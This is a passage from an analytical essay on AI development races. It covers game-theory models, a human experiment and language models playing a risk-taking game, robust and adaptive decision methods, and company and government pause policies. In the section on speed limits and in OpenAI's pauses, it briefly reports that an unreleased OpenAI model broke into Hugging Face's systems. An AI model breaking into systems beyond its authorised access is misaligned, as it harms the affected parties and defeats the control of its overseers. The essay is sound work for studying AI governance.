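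The two papers therefore agree about very decisive races, and the 2016 model is the extreme case of the later one. Noise in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* works much like low decisiveness.

In the worked example, information about the lead does no harm, because the rival races regardless of what it knows. But a rival that was holding back for safety might start racing if it learned that it was only weeks behind. So a leader that publishes its estimate of the gap should consider that rivals may read it.

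Like the 2016 model, the example assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that a race is more dangerous the more the loser's safety work matters, because each side is tempted to rely on the other's safety work.

### Seeing the rival stop

Each player decides once in the games above and in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, which adds market structure to the 2016 model. Real developers can watch each other and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, studies two equally advanced firms that do so. It quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

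In this model, each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The chance of a disaster that ends all profits grows as the more advanced firm advances further, and the danger ends when both firms have stopped for good. At some point each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow.

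The two firms still go further than a firm without competition would. In one illustration, with parameters chosen for convenience, they stop after about 3.5 units of time, while a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9. The danger per unit of time is almost twice as high at the later stopping point.

Suppose instead that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first falls behind and is still exposed to the danger while its rival keeps racing. If the delay is short, both firms stop, but somewhat late, because each would prefer to stop second.

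A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. If that suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because it gives each firm more reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises only when the more advanced firm is ahead of it. A firm can race or follow a policy of pacing. Under pacing, the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research, the follower races until it catches up, and then they advance together at the speed of safety research.

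Of the two policies, only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

When two firms are level with each other and with safety research, they do better if both pace than if both race, provided the danger outweighs the extra profit from racing. For example, if profits would grow by 30% a year with racing and 10% with pacing, both firms gain from pacing together once the danger is equivalent to a risk of about 20% a year. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would pace at lower levels of danger.

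Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If new capabilities become visible only when a firm deploys them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so a rival gets less assurance from their public statements of support for pacing than from seeing what they are training.

### People in a simulated race

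Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired volunteers online and told each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20% chance of being the last.

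The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The final analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. A separate test of each person's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

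The payoffs help explain why people took such risks. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. If both always play unsafe, they can expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. But a player who plays unsafe once against someone who always plays safe wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%. The race is very decisive and information is public, and theory predicts the most corner-cutting under these conditions.

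The other player's previous move was the best predictor of a person's choice. Among players who had just played safe, an opponent's unsafe move was associated with about 80% higher odds of an unsafe choice. When both had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, so followers took more risks than leaders. This last result is only just statistically significant, and it disappears when the analysis leaves out players' first moves.

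After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate reverses, and being ahead is associated with slightly more risk-taking. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their main predictions had failed, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

Every player could see both positions at all times, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when they are unsure of their lead. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides. A shared danger might make people more careful, or it might tempt them to rely on others to be careful.

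### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared 60 players from each of seven language models, playing the same game, with 340 people from the original experiment. Over the first five rounds, 56% of the people's choices were unsafe. The share was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

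GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but did not play like a person. People responded most to the opponent's last move and varied widely, while most of the models behaved within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 responded to the level of risk far more than people did, playing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

Other races had three to five players and used only the two small OpenAI models. The table shows how often players chose unsafe development, by their position before the move. Players tied for first count as leaders.

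| Model and instructions | Leading | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no instructions about risk | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, told to accept a lot of risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no instructions about risk | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as people seemed to. When told to accept a lot of risk, it took more risks when it was ahead. This may be because unsafe moves are faster, so players that take more risks are more likely to be in front. GPT-5.4-nano's choices depended little on its position and a great deal on its instructions. It chose unsafe moves about 3% of the time when told to be cautious and 99% of the time when told to accept a lot of risk.

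It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. In a separate test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence about human leaders. They are more relevant to a leader that takes strategic advice from AI systems, because they suggest that the advice may depend on the wording of the question.

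### Using the games in a real decision

The players in each of these models know more than an AI leader does. Depending on the model, they know the gap exactly, know the probability of each possible capability, or start level. None of the models covers a leader that faces deep uncertainty about its lead, so they cannot be used to determine whether it should use expected value, maximin or minimax regret. The players are also single decision-makers who work out the consequences of every move, whereas a government answers to voters and to companies that compete with one another.

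The games are more useful for deciding what to investigate. If the rival's behavior is fixed, the leader benefits most from knowing the size of its lead. If the rival may respond, it can be more useful to know whether the rival fears a catastrophe enough to wait, and how quickly each side would notice the other racing. Inspections could help with the second question even if the size of the lead remained unknown.

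## Robust and adaptive strategies

The rules described so far choose one option from a fixed list, which the leader then carries out. Planners who face deep uncertainty often instead look for the conditions in which a promising strategy fails, change the strategy to cope with them, and put off part of the decision until they know more.

### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out this approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the American research institute RAND. They were studying how economies could grow for a century without ruining the environment, a question on which no forecast deserves much trust. They therefore had a computer model generate a very large number of possible futures, and looked for strategies that did reasonably well in most of them compared with the alternatives. Planners now call the method robust decision-making.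 It repeats a cycle:

1. Propose a strategy.
2. Work out how well it does in many possible states, without deciding how likely each one is.
3. Find the conditions in which it does badly.
4. Add hedges against those conditions.
5. Test the new version, and continue until the remaining failures are ones the decision-maker can accept or cannot prevent.

The leader in the example could start with the 4-month delay, which both minimax regret and expected value with equal weights recommend. For the test, let the lead be any whole number of months from 1 to 12, and let the chance of catastrophe from racing run from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points. The rival either races or delays for as long as the leader does, which makes 216 states. The 4-month delay does worse than racing in 27 of them, the states where the lead is under 4 months and the rival races. In those states, the chance of catastrophe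 affects only the size of the loss, which is 36 points at a 10% chance and 4 points at 90%.

The useful result is a description of the condition under which the delay fails, which is short enough for people to argue about. The leader should not conclude that the delay has a one-in-eight chance of failing, because that would treat every state on the list as equally likely. The leader can instead ask how likely the failure condition would have to be before racing became the better choice. With a 40% chance of catastrophe, the answer is about 45%. This matches the expected-value threshold, but the leader reaches it without first settling on a prior.

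Several hedges would help. Better security would lower the chance that a theft wipes out the lead, and an agreement with inspections would raise the chance that the rival slows too. The leader could shorten its delay by moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, as in Gan's other model. It could also let the length of the delay depend on what it learns.

### Pausing to measure the lead

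Suppose the leader pauses for 1 month and measures its lead. It then either resumes at full speed or extends the delay to 4 or 8 months in total. If the measurement is perfect, the results are:

| Option | Lead of 2 months | Lead of 5 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Delay 4 months | 36 | 80 | 80 |
| Delay 8 months | 36 | 36 | 90 |
| Pause 1 month, measure, then choose | 66.4 | 80 | 90 |

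This staged option dominates the other three, so it is the best choice under expected value, maximin and minimax regret. With equal weights on the three leads, its expected value is 78.8. That is more than the 76.7 a leader could expect from the original options if it knew its lead in advance, because the month of safety work itself cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40% to about 34%.

In the second round of the cycle, the leader tests the staged option and finds two ways it can fail. The lead may be shorter than a month, for example after a theft, or the leader may mistake a short lead for a long one. If it misreads a 2-month lead with probability *e*, the option is worth 66.4 − 30.4*e* at that lead, which is better than racing as long as *e* is below about 21%. That limit falls to about 4% if racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and rises to about 61% if the chance is 80%, so a leader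 that thinks racing is fairly safe needs to measure its lead much more accurately.

If the measurement can be wrong at all, a leader using maximin chooses a fixed 1-month delay, which is worth 66.4 at every lead. Measuring helps a leader that gives some weight to the longer leads. If the three leads are weighted equally, the staged option beats the fixed delay even if the leader misreads every 2-month lead, provided it reads the other two correctly.

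Overestimating the lead loses more points than underestimating it. Mistaking a 2-month lead for a 5-month one loses 30.4 points, while the opposite mistake loses 13.6. Mistaking a 5-month lead for a 9-month one loses 44 points, while the opposite mistake loses 10. A leader unsure which of two estimates is right should therefore usually act on the shorter one.

Suppose errors in measuring the lead follow a bell curve and the leader treats any reading above 3.5 months as a long lead. To misread a 2-month lead less than 21% of the time, the leader needs those errors to have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical error) below about 1.9 months. Present methods probably do not achieve that, because ChinaTalk's two-month correction for unreleased models is rough and Epoch AI's error ranges can be wide. If a rival 2 months behind secretly held its best model back for another month and a half,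 the leader would misread the lead as long half the time.

A month is also short, and it may pass without an important model appearing. But during a pause the leader may see whether the rival slows down when it has less new work to copy, which benchmarks cannot show.

Repeated measurement helps more than one careful reading if the errors are independent. Suppose the leader decides one month at a time whether to continue. With a 2-month lead, the rival overtakes only if the leader misreads the lead after both the first and second months. At that lead, this plan beats racing as long as each reading is wrong less than about half the time. But if one hidden model causes both errors, the second reading adds nothing, and the limit on the error rate is again about 21%.

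### Info-gap theory

A leader that does not fully trust its best estimate of its lead can also ask how wrong the estimate could be before its plan fails. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim built info-gap theory around this question. The leader chooses the lowest payoff it would accept. For each option, it then finds the largest error *α* such that the payoff stays acceptable at every lead within *α* months of the estimate. Ben-Haim calls this error the option's robustness, and the leader picks the most robust option.

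Suppose the leader estimates its lead at 9 months and will accept no payoff below 70. The 4-month delay can tolerate an error of 5 months and the 8-month delay an error of 1 month, while racing never reaches 70, so the leader delays for 4 months. If it will accept 60, racing tolerates any error and is the most robust option. If it insists on 85, only the 8-month delay qualifies. The leader can choose the acceptable payoff to suit what it already wanted to do, much as it can with the weight in Hurwicz's rule.

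Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised the theory for years. He objects that it is presented as a way to handle severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a guess, yet examines only the neighbourhood of that guess. In the example, a 2-month lead lies outside the 5-month margin, so being overtaken at that lead could be worth 36 or −1,000 without changing the recommendation. He also argues that the theory is really a form of maximin, because it judges each neighbourhood by its worst point. Ben-Haim replies that maximin needs a known worst case, whereas info-gap theory sets no limit on how wrong the estimate may be.

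Sniedovich seems right that one can rewrite the calculation as a maximin problem, but his first objection matters more to an AI leader. The leader could answer it by repeating the calculation from many estimates. This would be close to the wide test in robust decision-making, and the result would no longer depend much on a single estimate.

### Warning signs fixed in advance

An adaptive plan specifies at the start what the decision-maker will watch, which readings will trigger a change and what the change will be. For example, under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the planners of London's flood defences track sea level and other indicators, and bring major works forward or delay them as the readings change.

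An AI leader could similarly announce that it will end its delay when the rival's models come within a stated distance of its own. That sign has to appear early enough for the leader to respond. If the leader needs three months to notice the sign, agree on what it means and return to full speed, a rival two months behind will overtake it whichever sign it chose. The staged option assumes that the leader can restart at once.

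Choosing beforehand which signs would end a delay makes it harder to reinterpret them later. During the delay, people who want to resume can treat any rumour about the rival as proof, and people who want to keep waiting can explain away real evidence. A plan also guards against the reversals that Al-Najjar and Weinstein found in ambiguity-averse choices.

If the leader publishes the trigger for changing its strategy, a rival learns how weak it must look to avoid setting it off. Looking weak is easy if the leader reacts only to released models, because the rival can keep its best model hidden. Chip purchases, electricity use at data centres and inspectors' reports are harder to fake, though none of them shows exactly how good a hidden model is.

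Much of this preparation can happen before any delay. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The leader in the example could similarly learn to measure its lead while still racing. If that reduced the errors in later readings, the staged option would be safer.

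### Limiting the danger and the delay together

A regulator could also promise fixed limits. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the monthly risk each company may create, and a country afraid of being overtaken also needs a limit on delay. Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both limits without knowing how productive safety research is.

In Gan's model, the cap allows about 1.6% risk a month for each of three companies, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Safety research reduces the danger of every later model. The test has four steps:

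1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. If safety research used all of the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them at least 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the limit on delay adds 12, which makes 30.
4. The two limits can therefore hold together only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan's baseline.

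That baseline comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. This implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, a figure nobody has measured.

Meeting the 57% condition is not enough, because the company also needs computing power to build its models. Gan gives a schedule that works if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Since its computing power has quadrupled by then, the same capability research takes one eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose about 13%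 of the value of five years of service. Gan's analysis does not settle whether any schedule would work if productivity is between 57% and 69%.

These results assume a 12-month lead. Applying Gan's formulas to a 5-month lead shows that no schedule works unless safety research is at least about 75% as productive as the baseline, and Gan's own schedule needs about 97%. With a 2-month lead, the figures are about 86% and 120%. A leader that cannot rule out a 2-month lead could rely on Gan's schedule only if safety research is more productive than the baseline, and the baseline is itself a guess.

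If half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones, Gan's schedule needs more than the baseline productivity even with a 12-month lead. The cap alone guarantees only that the chance of catastrophe over 30 months stays below about 77%, and the lower figure of 8% comes from the schedule.

If the regulator enforced the cap and dropped the limit on delay, the danger would stay under control, but the delay would reduce the lead. In Gan's simulations, the cap requires 25 months of delay if safety research is half as productive as in the baseline and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under rules that fix the shares of computing power, the delay is known in advance but the danger varies.

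### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In Gan's model the regulator is unsure how well safety research works. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a regulator that is unsure about the company it regulates. In each period the company decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and people learn which by using it on a larger scale or by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing than society to take risks, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator does not know how much more the company knows or how far its interests differ from society's.

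The proposed rule limits how far the company may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the limit at how far it would have scaled the technology by then if it ran the company itself, using only its own information. It adjusts the limit as it learns more, and the company can choose any scale within the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst case. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than its own preferred pace. If the company does know more, it may choose to stay below the limit. Because it is more willing to gamble than society, it would hold back only if the news were bad enough that society gains from its restraint. So the company's extra knowledge never makes the result worse than the regulator's own pace. Among rules with this guarantee, it is also the only one that the regulator would have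 no reason to abandon halfway, provided the technology has a finite number of levels.

The rule uses maximin for the company's knowledge and motives, but expected value for the danger, because the regulator starts with a probability that the technology is harmful.

The proof does not cover an AI race, because the model contains only one company. Going slowly in the model only delays benefits, but in a race it may let a more reckless competitor win, so a company's restraint is not necessarily good for society. A regulator concerned about a rival would need a limit that also responds to evidence about the lead, and nobody has shown that the guarantee holds for such a limit.

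The June 2026 version of the paper describes the 2023 call for a pause as premature because stronger AI systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. By August, OpenAI was tightening its safety practices after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An adaptive limit should respond to news of this kind.

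### Rules that companies have adopted

Under its original policy, Anthropic based its safeguards on what its own models could do, whether or not other developers did the same. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who pushed for a later change, notes that the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Apart from that warning, the commitment resembles a rule that ranks avoiding catastrophe above every other goal, though it counted only catastrophes from Anthropic's own models. A company that kept to it would slow down if its safeguards were not ready, even with a 2-month lead.

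Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, contains a separate set of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change as a move away from "binding ourselves to the mast".

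Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay under two conditions. The model must be highly capable, which roughly means that it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic must also have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

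This is close to maximin for a leader that has ruled out the shortest leads. In the example, a company that cannot exclude a 2-month lead has no duty to delay. Once it can exclude one, it delays for as long as its lead safely allows. The company needs clear evidence to start delaying but only a change of belief to stop, so doubt counts against delay in both decisions. Anthropic does not define "significant", so the plan's warning sign has no numerical threshold. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the commitment applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In practice, much depends on its judgement at the time.

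Under a second commitment, if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can. This resembles the joint delay in the example, which is the best choice under every rule if the leader is certain that the rival will keep to it.

OpenAI's rule depends on what a rival has done, so it does not require an estimate of the lead. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning resembles expected value because it depends on how much harm OpenAI's model would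 add in a world that already contains the rival's. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it has confirmed what the rival did, so doubt has the opposite effect from the one it has under Anthropic's rule.

That provision may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI recently paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these pauses to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might cross the framework's most serious threshold for hacking ability. The size of OpenAI's lead did not trigger the pauses, so they are closer to Anthropic's old rule than to its new one.

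### The AI Futures Project's options for governments

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for an international deal that would put off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* reported. In August it described what the United States could do before any such deal. The AI Futures Project lists four options:

- a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers;
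- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish;
- a ban on using a model for AI research until, say, nine months after its training ended;
- a cap on each company's risk, for example 1% existential risk a month, which outside assessors would enforce.

The group would start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, and then adopt either the second or the third option. It considers the risk cap the best regime but the hardest to run. Fixed shares of computing power gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, whereas a risk cap slows companies most near the end, when the danger is greatest. The group admits that even 1% a month is an enormous risk; by comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

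The proposal as a whole is an adaptive strategy. The United States could respond in kind if China also regulates, or loosen the cap if China speeds up. In response to the fear of losing, the group writes that "if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, the US can speed up again to stay ahead". This is the staged option on a national scale, and it depends on the same measurement. The group works from its best estimate that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, while a leader using maximin would plan for the shortest time it could not rule out. The group doesn't say what would count as imminent, so a government would have to decide that during the delay, amid disagreement.

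The method for setting the risk figure is also close to expected value, since regulators would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 2%. The average is 0.9%, so the company passes. An ambiguity-averse regulator would focus on the 2% estimate and make the company slow down.
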